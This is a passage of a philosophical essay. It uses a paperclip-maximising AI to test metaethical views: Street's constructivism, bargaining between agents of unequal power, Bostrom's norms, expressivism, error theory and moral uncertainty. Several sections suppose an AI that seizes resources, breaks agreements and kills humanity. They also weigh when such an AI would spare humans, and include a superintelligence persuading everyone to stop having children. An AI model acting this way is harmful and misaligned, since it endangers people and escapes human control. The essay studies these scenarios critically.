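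Chappell therefore offers Indy a choice between two sessions in an experience machine. In the first, he suffers intensely on Tuesday, but the machine makes him believe it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself from the suffering. In the second, he suffers moderately on Wednesday. If he chooses the second, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses the first, he no longer looks reasonable.

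Chappell seems right that Street made Indy look sensible by taking away his suffering. But Street's theory doesn't require him to look sensible. She can say that a man who knowingly chooses the Tuesday session has bizarre values, and that no fact about pain shows them to be mistaken. She can also explain why he strikes us as irrational. Everyone we know cares about their own agony whatever the day, so when someone appears to choose agony over a milder pain, we expect that he has misunderstood something. This explanation won't satisfy anyone who finds it obvious that the man has a reason to avoid the machine, and for them the example remains good evidence for realism.

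A Clippy that feels nothing is a better test of the theory than one that takes pleasure in every paperclip, just as Chappell's man is a better test than Indy. People already value pleasure, so they may find it easier to accept that Clippy makes no mistake if they imagine it enjoying its paperclips.

### The ideally coherent Caligula

Clippy does terrible things without wanting anyone to suffer. A harder case is the philosopher Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, an emperor whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He knows all the relevant facts, and none of his values conflict. Street accepts that, on her account, he has reasons to torture people and makes no mistake by his own standards in doing so.

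Some Kantians, including Korsgaard, deny that a Caligula who values making others suffer could be coherent, since they think valuing anything commits him to valuing humanity. Others grant that we can imagine him without contradiction, but argue that he still has no reason to cause suffering, given facts about human sensibility and interdependence. James Lenman, whose own view is broadly Humean, also thinks constructivists must rule out torture for fun. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wants to do this through deliberation in a lasting community, and he regards a Caligula as a sign of political collapse rather than of poor reflection.

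Street's conclusion is less permissive than it sounds. Her claim that Caligula has a reason to torture people means only that torturing them follows from what he values. It doesn't give anyone else a reason to let him. His victims and everyone who cares about them have excellent reasons to lock him up. If Street is right, we can still call Caligula cruel and stop him, but we can't say that he has overlooked a reason to be kind. A real emperor probably would have overlooked one, because real people also want friends and safety, and ruling by terror tends to deprive them of both.

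### Why contingency is not indifference

Street accepts that what matters to us is contingent. With a different history, we might have valued what Caligula values without breaking any rule of valuing. She compares our values to love, which is also contingent but still has a powerful hold on us.

The philosopher Michael Bratman objected in 2012 that love's driving force is different from its authority. A craving for cigarettes has plenty of force, but most smokers don't think it gives them much reason to smoke. Street can answer that the craving doesn't survive scrutiny because it conflicts with the smoker's other values, while a mother's love for her child does because it fits with nearly everything else she cares about. This is a good reply about any single value, but it can't be extended to a person's values as a whole, because someone who set them all aside at once would have nothing left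 to judge them by.

Street holds that claims about reasons are true or false only relative to some practical standpoint. If you set aside everything you care about and then ask whether F is better than P, your question has no answer. People who fear that nothing matters without a stance-independent measure often try to ask the question this way. If you ask as somebody who cares whether conscious beings enjoy their lives, the answer is easy. Discovering that you could have cared about something else doesn't move you to a standpoint from which F is unimportant.

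If this is right, P2 is false. The preference for F is contingent, but for most people it follows from many of their other values, so it isn't unreasoned. They could also be wrong about it if it rested on a mistake about what F or P contains.

Critics complain that a standard based mostly on consistency is too weak. They say it can't explain how people improve morally over time, and that when someone's values conflict, it may imply there is no reason to choose either option. This would matter in comparing F with B, the universe of hedonium, about which many people have conflicting intuitions. Few people have a value that pulls them towards P.

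In later work, Street has looked for something closer to objectivity. She suggests that every agent might face the same problem, which is that agents become attached to things and then lose them, and that ethics might be the best solution to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Street draws on Buddhist thought and suggests that we can solve this problem by identifying with pure awareness, a point of view that isn't vulnerable to loss and leads to compassion. A conscious Clippy might face the problem too, since it could lose its paperclips to rust. But a Clippy without awareness couldn't adopt the solution. It is also unclear whether someone no longer attached to anything would still want F to exist, or would only want any suffering in it to end.

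### Bargains between agents with different ends

Korsgaard looks for values that every agent must share. A less ambitious project is to look for norms that agents have reason to follow even if they share no values. *Subjectivism and moral authority* traces moral authority partly to such norms. On that account, the passer-by who tells the men in the alley to stop treats them as members of a community rather than as a danger like a tiger or an avalanche.

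A simple calculation shows when Clippy would have such a reason. Suppose that you and Clippy could either fight over a stock of resources or divide it, and that each of you values resources in proportion to the amount you get. If Clippy would win a fight with probability *p*, and the fight would destroy a fraction *d* of the resources, Clippy can expect *p*(1 − *d*) of the stock from fighting, and you can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). A division benefits both of you if each side's share is larger than what it could expect from fighting.

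| Clippy's chance of winning | Resources lost in a fight | What you could get from a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% to 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 8% to 28% |
| 99% | 1% | about 1% to 2% |
| 100% | 0% | nothing |

When the two sides are evenly matched and would lose a lot by fighting, both have good reason to adopt a norm against it. As Clippy becomes stronger and has less to lose from war, it has reason to offer you less and less, and eventually nothing. Carlsmith notes that the practical benefits of tolerance often depend on agents having broadly comparable power, and that in the usual stories about a paperclip maximiser, one side has all of it. He thinks there may be important stages before then when humans and AIs are more evenly matched.

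Carlsmith also mentions the possibility that agents should choose their norms from behind a veil of ignorance, before knowing who will be strong. A Clippy that didn't know how powerful it would be might well agree that the strong must spare the weak, because it might turn out to be weak. But once Clippy knows that it is strong, it needs a further reason to act on what it would have agreed to earlier. It would have one if it had made a binding commitment, or if other agents would reward it for being the kind of agent that keeps such agreements. Otherwise the veil expresses an ideal of fairness that Clippy doesn't share.

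### Norms with power behind them

Bostrom (2022), in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, describes morality as the product of something like this process. People learn to predict what will make others angry with them. Groups develop norms, and powerful or prestigious members have more say in them. For Bostrom, a society's moral norms are the rules that describe how its members would praise and blame one another if we slightly idealised their responses, for example by correcting plain errors of fact. He keeps the idealisation slight because people have to live with their neighbours as they are, and it helps them little if those neighbours would forgive them after a million years of reflection.

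One of Bostrom's examples resembles your dispute with Clippy. A blue community believes that everybody ought to favour it exclusively, and a green community believes the same about itself. If they have little contact, each can treat the other's "ought" as a different word. If they have to deal with each other, Bostrom recommends saying that they really disagree. On this account, a community is right only if its view would prevail under slightly idealised conditions. If neither would, both are wrong. He thinks the communities should then try to develop norms they can share.

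The colours can be replaced with utopia and paperclips. You and Clippy have reflected as much as you can, and neither of you has persuaded the other. By Bostrom's test, it is false both that everybody ought to build a utopia and that everybody ought to make paperclips. You and Clippy might still agree on a rule for dividing planets.

Bostrom recognises that norms shaped by the powerful may not protect the weak. He answers that protective norms can still arise, for instance when members of an elite need allies among the wider population, or when influential people are kind. Neither condition would hold for a Clippy that had all the power, since it would need no allies and care about nobody.

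Bostrom also suggests, more speculatively, that there may be someone stronger than Clippy. He uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings dominate reality at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, a god, or whoever is running the simulation, if we live in one. Their norms would form a higher morality, which we could follow by cooperating, being modest and not harming things they are likely to care about. He says one good reason to rescue a bumblebee that strays into your house is "to play C with the great unknown", where C stands for cooperating.

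Even an unrivalled Clippy might spare humanity for a similar reason. The norm would still depend on power, because Clippy would be restraining itself in case other agents have power over it or over paperclips elsewhere. The content of higher morality also depends on who the host is. If paperclip maximisers dominate the cosmos, their norms might well favour P. Bostrom hopes that weaker beings might get a little influence over the host's norms, but a rule that gave humans some influence could also give Clippy some.

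### What cooperation leaves undecided

Norms that protect humans from Clippy may also entitle Clippy to a great deal. Carlsmith imagines that his peaceful paperclip enthusiasts are cleverer, harder-working and better organised than everyone else. Without breaking a law or deceiving anyone, they gradually acquire most of the world's capital and then most of the resources of the future, which they turn into paperclips. Everyone else keeps a private domain that is enormous by today's standards. Carlsmith would still regard this as a catastrophic waste.

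Carlsmith also thinks AIs with unfamiliar values may deserve a say. Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition would give every human being influence over the future, partly out of fairness. If we already shared the world with intelligent AIs whose interests mattered morally, Carlsmith doubts that we could exclude them just because they wanted different things, an argument people could also use to exclude one another.

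Cooperative norms therefore condemn how Clippy brings about P in the usual story, where it breaks its agreements, seizes what belongs to others and kills them. But these norms don't show that a universe of paperclips is worse than a flourishing one. If you and Clippy divided the empty planet fairly, the agreement would settle who controlled each half, and you could both keep it while disagreeing about which half was worth having.

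The norms don't even guarantee that anything like F will survive. Carlsmith points out that a society could respect property and pass all its laws democratically while love, joy and even consciousness disappeared. Unless the universe happens to favour these things, they will last only if some agents who care about them have enough power to preserve them.

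## What reasons remain if no ranking is objective

People who care about love and joy might be able to preserve them and still wonder whether they have any reason to. Suppose they accept P1, that no stance-independent measure ranks futures, and also P2, so that their preference for the flourishing future (F) over the paperclip future (P) is arbitrary. To conclude that they have no reason to prevent P, they would also need P3, that an arbitrary preference gives no reason to act.

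### Caring without outside backing

In *If Nothing Matters*, Kahane retells a story about the philosopher R. M. Hare, whose young Swiss guest read Camus and fell into despair because he thought nothing mattered. Hare asked him what the word "matters" is for. Hare's answer was that we use it to express concern, and that concern is always somebody's. The guest admitted he was concerned about many things, and according to Hare the crisis passed.

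Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard have developed this idea much further. For Gibbard, judging that F is better than P is, roughly, planning to choose F, and people can make such plans even for situations that will never arise. On a view like this, "I have a reason to prevent P" expresses the weight the speaker gives to what P would lack, rather than reporting a fact to be discovered, so caring about the future doesn't need the support of an objective ranking.

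P3 then becomes an evaluative claim. Someone who says that arbitrary preferences give no reasons is refusing to give weight to preferences with a contingent history. Expressivists need not share that refusal. Most of us give weight to our concern for a sick friend, even if we only met because a teacher sat us at the same desk.

Blackburn, who calls his project quasi-realism, tries to show that an expressivist can say almost everything a realist says. He would treat the sentence "F would be better than P even if everyone came to prefer paperclips" as expressing the speaker's present attitude. She imagines a world where everyone prefers paperclips and still favours F. She can therefore talk as if P1 were false, but she won't explain her attitude by saying that she detected an existing truth about F. Clippy could be a quasi-realist too, and insist that paperclips would be better even if nobody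 wanted them. The speaker would say that Clippy was wrong, again expressing her own attitude.

An old objection to expressivism is that a sentence can contain a moral claim without asserting it. Someone can say "If F is better than P, Clippy's makers did something terrible" without favouring F. So "F is better than P" can't mean what it does simply because it expresses approval, and expressivists have to explain how the same words work both on their own and inside an "if" clause.

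*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) raises a further difficulty for noncognitivists, which is that people can be more or less certain of a moral claim. A woman might be nearly sure that F is slightly better than B, the universe of hedonium, or only half sure that it is vastly better. Her desire for F has only one strength, which can't represent both how sure she is and how much better she thinks F is. The book finds that accounting for both is surprisingly hard for noncognitivists, though perhaps not impossible. If they can't, people who care about F will still care about it, but we will need another account of what they mean when they call it better.

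### If nothing matters

The error theorist holds that "F is better than P" tries to state a stance-independent truth, and that no such truth exists. Kahane sets out the version that covers all value: nothing matters objectively, and to matter is to matter objectively, so nothing matters. Hare rejected the second premise. If that premise is right, Hare talked his guest out of believing that nothing matters only by changing the subject, since the guest had never doubted that he cared about things.

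If there are no reasons of any kind, P3 is true whether or not our values are contingent, but then even a well-founded preference gives no reason to act. Many error theorists don't deny all reasons. J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce, for example, reject moral facts but think that people have good practical grounds for maintaining morality.

To an error theorist, the loss is real in the sense that when we talk about value, we assume something that doesn't exist. That doesn't settle whether anyone should be upset. Nagel (1979), in *Mortal questions*, writes that if nothing matters from the standpoint of eternity, "then that does not matter either". He suggests that we approach our absurd lives with irony instead of heroism or despair. Kahane accepts the first point but objects to the second, because if there are no reasons, there is no reason to be ironic either.

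That leaves the psychological question of whether people who came to believe that nothing matters would carry on as before. Mackie thought that giving up objective values could make people care less, at least for a time. Joyce proposes that we treat morality as a useful fiction. Jonas Olson thinks that we can keep our moral beliefs in daily life and remember the error theory when we do philosophy, while Bart Streumer thinks that nobody can really believe the error theory.

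Kahane expects a much larger change. A man who is persuaded that there are no witches stops believing that his neighbour is a witch. Similarly, someone who truly came to believe that nothing matters would stop believing that suffering matters. Kahane thinks she would also lose many of her concerns, because they depend on such beliefs. He concludes that we should fear a mistaken belief in nihilism, not nihilism itself, and that this gives us a reason to avoid the belief.

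Losing beliefs about value would probably weaken some concerns more than others. A mother who lost all such beliefs would very likely still run after a child heading for the road. Concern for people who might live in a million years seems more fragile, because it depends little on affection and most people who have it were persuaded by an argument.

Carlsmith has a parable about concern that survives a loss of faith. Three tribes build and guard temples in honour of a god called Galumph. The first believes that Galumph floats above the temples in an undetectable realm. The second believes that Galumph is the temples themselves. The third has stopped believing in Galumph. Its members once expected to stop caring about the temples if they lost their faith, but they found that they loved the temples anyway, and they will fight to protect them.

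The third tribe is in the position of a nihilist who still cares about F. Carlsmith points out that nihilism is different from the view that we *ought* to be indifferent, which is itself a claim about what we ought to do. He also suspects that the gloom people associate with nihilism usually comes from depression, loneliness or disappointment, and that people blame it on metaethics. The parable shows that people who react like the third tribe wouldn't be making a mistake, but it doesn't show how many would react that way, so it doesn't refute Kahane's prediction.

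### Why an antirealist would still do ethics

If the third tribe can love whatever it loves, it may seem to have no use for moral philosophy. An antirealist faced with an awkward argument could dismiss it and follow her feelings in each case.

Carlsmith considers two common replies. One is that some people happen to like tidy principles. The other is that inconsistent people lose money, as Francene did when she paid for a series of holiday swaps that left her with the holiday she started with. He thinks both replies have some merit but miss what makes ethics feel important to him, which is closer to taking responsibility for what one is doing. He divides taking responsibility into understanding what it is possible to be, understanding what one actually is, and choosing.

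His example of what is possible is a version of the puzzle behind Arrhenius's theorems. On the first of four days, you say that a slightly improved utopia with many barely happy lizards added would be better than the original. On the second, you say that a world of barely happy lizards alone would be better still. On the third, you say that the original utopia is far better than the lizard world, and on the fourth, that you would never have circular preferences. Each answer sounds fine, but nobody's preferences can fit all four, whatever the truth about metaethics. Someone comparing futures can make the same mistake by saying that only the amount of pleasure counts, that B contains the most pleasure, and that F is better than B. No ranking of futures fits all three claims, and until she notices this, she doesn't know what she is working for.

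Understanding oneself can be more uncomfortable. A man may sincerely say that he treats all men as equals while he owns slaves. Logic alone can't establish that he should free them, but it can show that his picture of himself is false.

The choosing is harder to describe, and Carlsmith admits he doesn't fully understand it. He imagines a diner who is horrified to hear of a man who keeps his dog in a cramped crate for months before killing and eating it. The diner then remembers that the pork on his plate came from a pig that lived in much the same way. He may discover that he feels the same horror about the pig. If he feels nothing, he can ask what the difference is. He might try the dog's soft fur as an answer, then find that a crated hippo, which has no soft fur, upsets him too. At some point he has to decide whether to be someone who cares about dogs and hippos but not pigs.

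Carlsmith concedes that antirealists have trouble explaining what it is to get ethics *right*. When we consider a concentration camp, appealing to what we would care about on reflection doesn't seem to be enough, though he also wonders whether an extra realm of objective facts would be. This is a fair objection to antirealism, but it doesn't establish P3. The diner's concern for dogs may be an accident of his upbringing, yet it still seems to give him a reason to object to the crate and to think about what he is eating. Someone who wants to know whether she would really prefer F to B is in a similar position.

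### Deciding when unsure about metaethics

Few people can be certain whether realism is true. *Realism and Rationality*, an essay on antirealism among self-described rationalists, points out that a committed antirealist could hardly be uncertain about normative facts, since on that view there aren't any. But someone who gives realism even a 5 per cent chance can be uncertain about them, and she has to decide how to take that chance into account.

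A standard method resembles calculating expected value. For each view, a person multiplies her degree of belief in it by how strongly it favours an option. Then she adds up the results. MacAskill and colleagues defend a form of this method, adjusted for views that lack the numbers it needs.

Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, argues that for practical purposes we should set aside any view on which no option is better than another, however probable it is. Suppose that a woman called Mia has a credence of 0.95 in the view that all futures are equally good, and 0.05 in a realist view that scores F at 100 and P at 0. If the first view gives every future the score *x*, the expected scores are:

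- F: 0.95*x* + 0.05 × 100 = 0.95*x* + 5
- P: 0.95*x* + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95*x*

F leads by 5 whatever *x* is. The view that Mia thinks is almost certainly true makes no difference to her choice.

The calculation works because "all futures are equally good" is a ranking. But someone who accepts P1 thinks there is no objective ranking, and a nihilist gives no scores, not even equal ones. We might replace the sum with a simpler rule: if some views you take seriously favour an option and none opposes it, choose that option. MacAskill showed in 2013 that this rule can produce circular preferences. Suppose one view ranks X above Y, another ranks Y above Z, and a third ranks Z above X, and no view can compare its remaining option with the two it ranks. Under this rule, Mia should prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

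A defender of Ross can reply that nihilism isn't like these views. If nothing is better than anything else, then neither F nor P is better than the other, and no third option is worse than one but not the other. That is close enough to a tie for a more careful rule to ignore nihilism without ranking options in a circle.

A harder problem is that the rule is a claim about what Mia *should* do. A thorough nihilist denies that anyone should do anything, so if Mia has a credence of 0.95 in thorough nihilism, she must think the rule is probably false. Ross's defenders could say that rational people must follow the rule whether or not they believe it. That would save the argument, but it is the kind of claim the nihilist rejects.

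### How a small credence can take over

Now suppose the first view is instead a subjectivist one, which ranks outcomes by what Mia cares about. Suppose also that P would arrive only long after everyone now alive had died, and that she could prevent it only by giving up nearly all her time with her family. Staying with her family is better by 1 point on the subjectivist view, and preventing P is better by 100 on the realist view. Weighted by her credences, that is 0.95 points for staying and 5 for preventing P, so she should work to prevent P, although she is 95 per cent confident in a view on which she should stay with her family.

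With these scores, the realist view wins whenever her credence in it is above 1 in 101. If its scores were a hundred times larger, a credence above about 1 in 10,000 would be enough. MacAskill and colleagues call this the problem of fanaticism. In the extreme case, a view on which some act is infinitely wrong outweighs every view with finite stakes. Mia should probably give some tiny credence to views on which each of her options is infinitely wrong, and to others on which each is infinitely right, so the method may give no answer. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the same problem arises with ordinary uncertainty, for example about whether going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven, and that a solution there would probably work here too.

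Mia's result also assumes that a point on the realist scale is worth as much as a point on the subjectivist one. Nothing so far supports this assumption. As with Clippy's utilities, multiplying all of a view's scores by 10 doesn't change the view itself but can reverse the decision.

| Points by which the subjectivist view favours her family | Weighted by 0.95 | Realist view, weighted by 0.05 | What Mia should do |
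|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 5 | Prevent P |
| 5 | 4.75 | 5 | Prevent P, narrowly |
| 10 | 9.5 | 5 | Stay with her family |

When nothing else connects two scales, MacAskill and colleagues recommend giving each view's scores the same variance. With only two options, the gap between the options is then equally large on both views, so the view with the higher credence always determines the choice. Mia would then stay at home. The comparison of 5 against 0.95 comes from the choice of scale at least as much as from her beliefs.

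### Against the realist's wager

Some people accept that realism is unlikely but still act as though it were true, because they think little or nothing would matter if it were false. Carlsmith calls this the realist's wager. His target is non-naturalist realism, the view that there are normative facts that can't be reduced to facts about the natural world. He imagines an angel called Martha who knows the truth about metaethics and offers you a deal. If that kind of realism is true, she gives you a hundred dollars. If it is false, she burns you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive.

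Suppose you have 1 per cent credence in realism and 99 per cent in nihilism. By the wager's arithmetic, the deal offers a dollar with no downside, since nothing matters in the worlds where the burning happens. Carlsmith thinks it is a terrible deal. One reason is that your credence is probably wrong, because you should give at least some weight to the possibility that things matter in a purely natural world. Another is that even if nihilism is true, you still don't want to burn, and neither do the children.

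A defender of the wager could say that decisions are about what we should do, so a view that contains no "should" has nothing to contribute. Carlsmith answers that this begs the question against a nihilist version of you, who would give up almost anything to avoid the fire. A grand council of the three tribes would make the same mistake if it burned all the third tribe's temples to add a few bricks to the other tribes' temples, reasoning that the third tribe had no Galumph to lose.

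Less extreme wagerers say only that things matter *more* if realism is true. Carlsmith imagines one with credences of 10 per cent in non-naturalist realism, 1 per cent in a naturalism on which things matter, and 89 per cent in nihilism. This person can press a red button that saves one life if realism is true, or a blue button that saves several lives if realism is false. If lives matter equally under realism and naturalism, and not at all under nihilism, the red button is better unless the blue one saves at least ten lives. If lives matter ten times as much under realism, the blue button has to save at least a hundred. The wagerer would then choose a 10 per cent chance of saving one life over a 90 per cent chance of saving 99. And if an impressive metaethics gets extra weight, it is hard to see why secular realism should get the most, since the commands of a god who made the universe would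 seem to deserve more.

Martha's deal is a strong objection to ignoring everything except realism. It doesn't show that we should ignore realism, and someone who gives both views a fair scale can still use the general method. If the two views value the same things, a life is worth the same on both under the natural scale, so metaethics alone can't produce a hundredfold difference. In Mia's case, the difference would have to come from a disagreement about what is valuable, such as whether distant strangers count as much as her family.

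Most people don't need a wager to choose F over P, because what they care about and what most realists believe both favour F. The wager could do harm when the choice is between F and B. Suppose Mia's subjectivist view favours F by 1 point, and she has a credence of 0.05 in hedonic realism, which favours B by 100. By the same calculation, she should turn everyone into hedonium because of a theory she thinks is 95% likely to be false.

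### The people killed on the way

In Mia's example, P comes after everyone now alive has died, but in the usual story Clippy kills them. In 2025 Torres classified views about human extinction by how they judge the process of going extinct and the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if people suffer or die early against their will. They disagree about whether anything else about extinction matters.

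| View | The process, if it kills people | Nobody existing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Bad | Adds nothing bad |
| Further-loss | Bad | Bad as well, perhaps far worse |
| Pro-extinctionist | Bad, according to most who hold the view | Better than continuing to exist |

The further-loss views include Yudkowsky's claim that a paperclip future would contain almost nothing of value, and Derek Parfit's claim that the difference between killing 99 per cent of humanity and killing everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 per cent. The arbitrariness argument is an objection to claims of this kind, and equally to pro-extinctionism, which also ranks a future without people against one with them. Equivalence theorists, including Torres, with some qualifications, can accept the argument's conclusion without giving up any part of their view, because they never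 objected to P on the ground of lost future value.

Equivalence theorists judge extinction by what happens to people. Suppose that a superintelligence persuaded everyone, by good arguments and without coercion, to stop having children, and humanity died out over 120 years. Equivalence theorists would see nothing bad in that, unless people suffered along the way. If the superintelligence instead killed more than eight billion people with drones and engineered diseases, they would call it the worst catastrophe possible. If it killed everyone instantly, without pain or warning, their verdict would depend on whether death can harm someone who never feels it coming.

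Removing a one-in-a-thousand risk that Clippy kills everybody would save eight million lives on average, counting only people now alive. Carl Sagan once estimated that 500 trillion people might live over the next ten million years if the population stayed steady, and counting them would add 500 billion lives. If the arbitrariness argument were sound, we would lose the 500 billion as a reason to prevent P, but we would still have the eight million, and governments spend a great deal to save far fewer.

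Some of the harm to people now alive also depends on the future. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that if we knew humanity was about to end, many of us would lose heart and become detached from much of what gives our lives value. An equivalence theorist can count that distress as a harm without thinking that an empty world is bad in itself. Even Barnett, who calls the preference for human values largely arbitrary, regards the death of every human as a tragedy.

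It would take a different argument to show that our objection to murder is arbitrary because no stance-independent fact makes murder wrong. That argument would need premises about what we owe one another instead of how futures rank. It would also need a much stronger version of P3, on which a man's wish not to be murdered gives him no reason to lock his door. People who find it plausible that nobody has a reason to care about distant galaxies rarely believe this stronger version.

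Redefining extinction doesn't justify Clippy's actions either. Bostrom has used "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, which would include Clippy. By that definition humanity would survive in P, but the eight billion people would still be dead. If Clippy instead waited until the last person had died of old age before making any paperclips, it would have killed nobody, and anyone who still objected to the paperclips would have to appeal to the value of what might have existed in their place.
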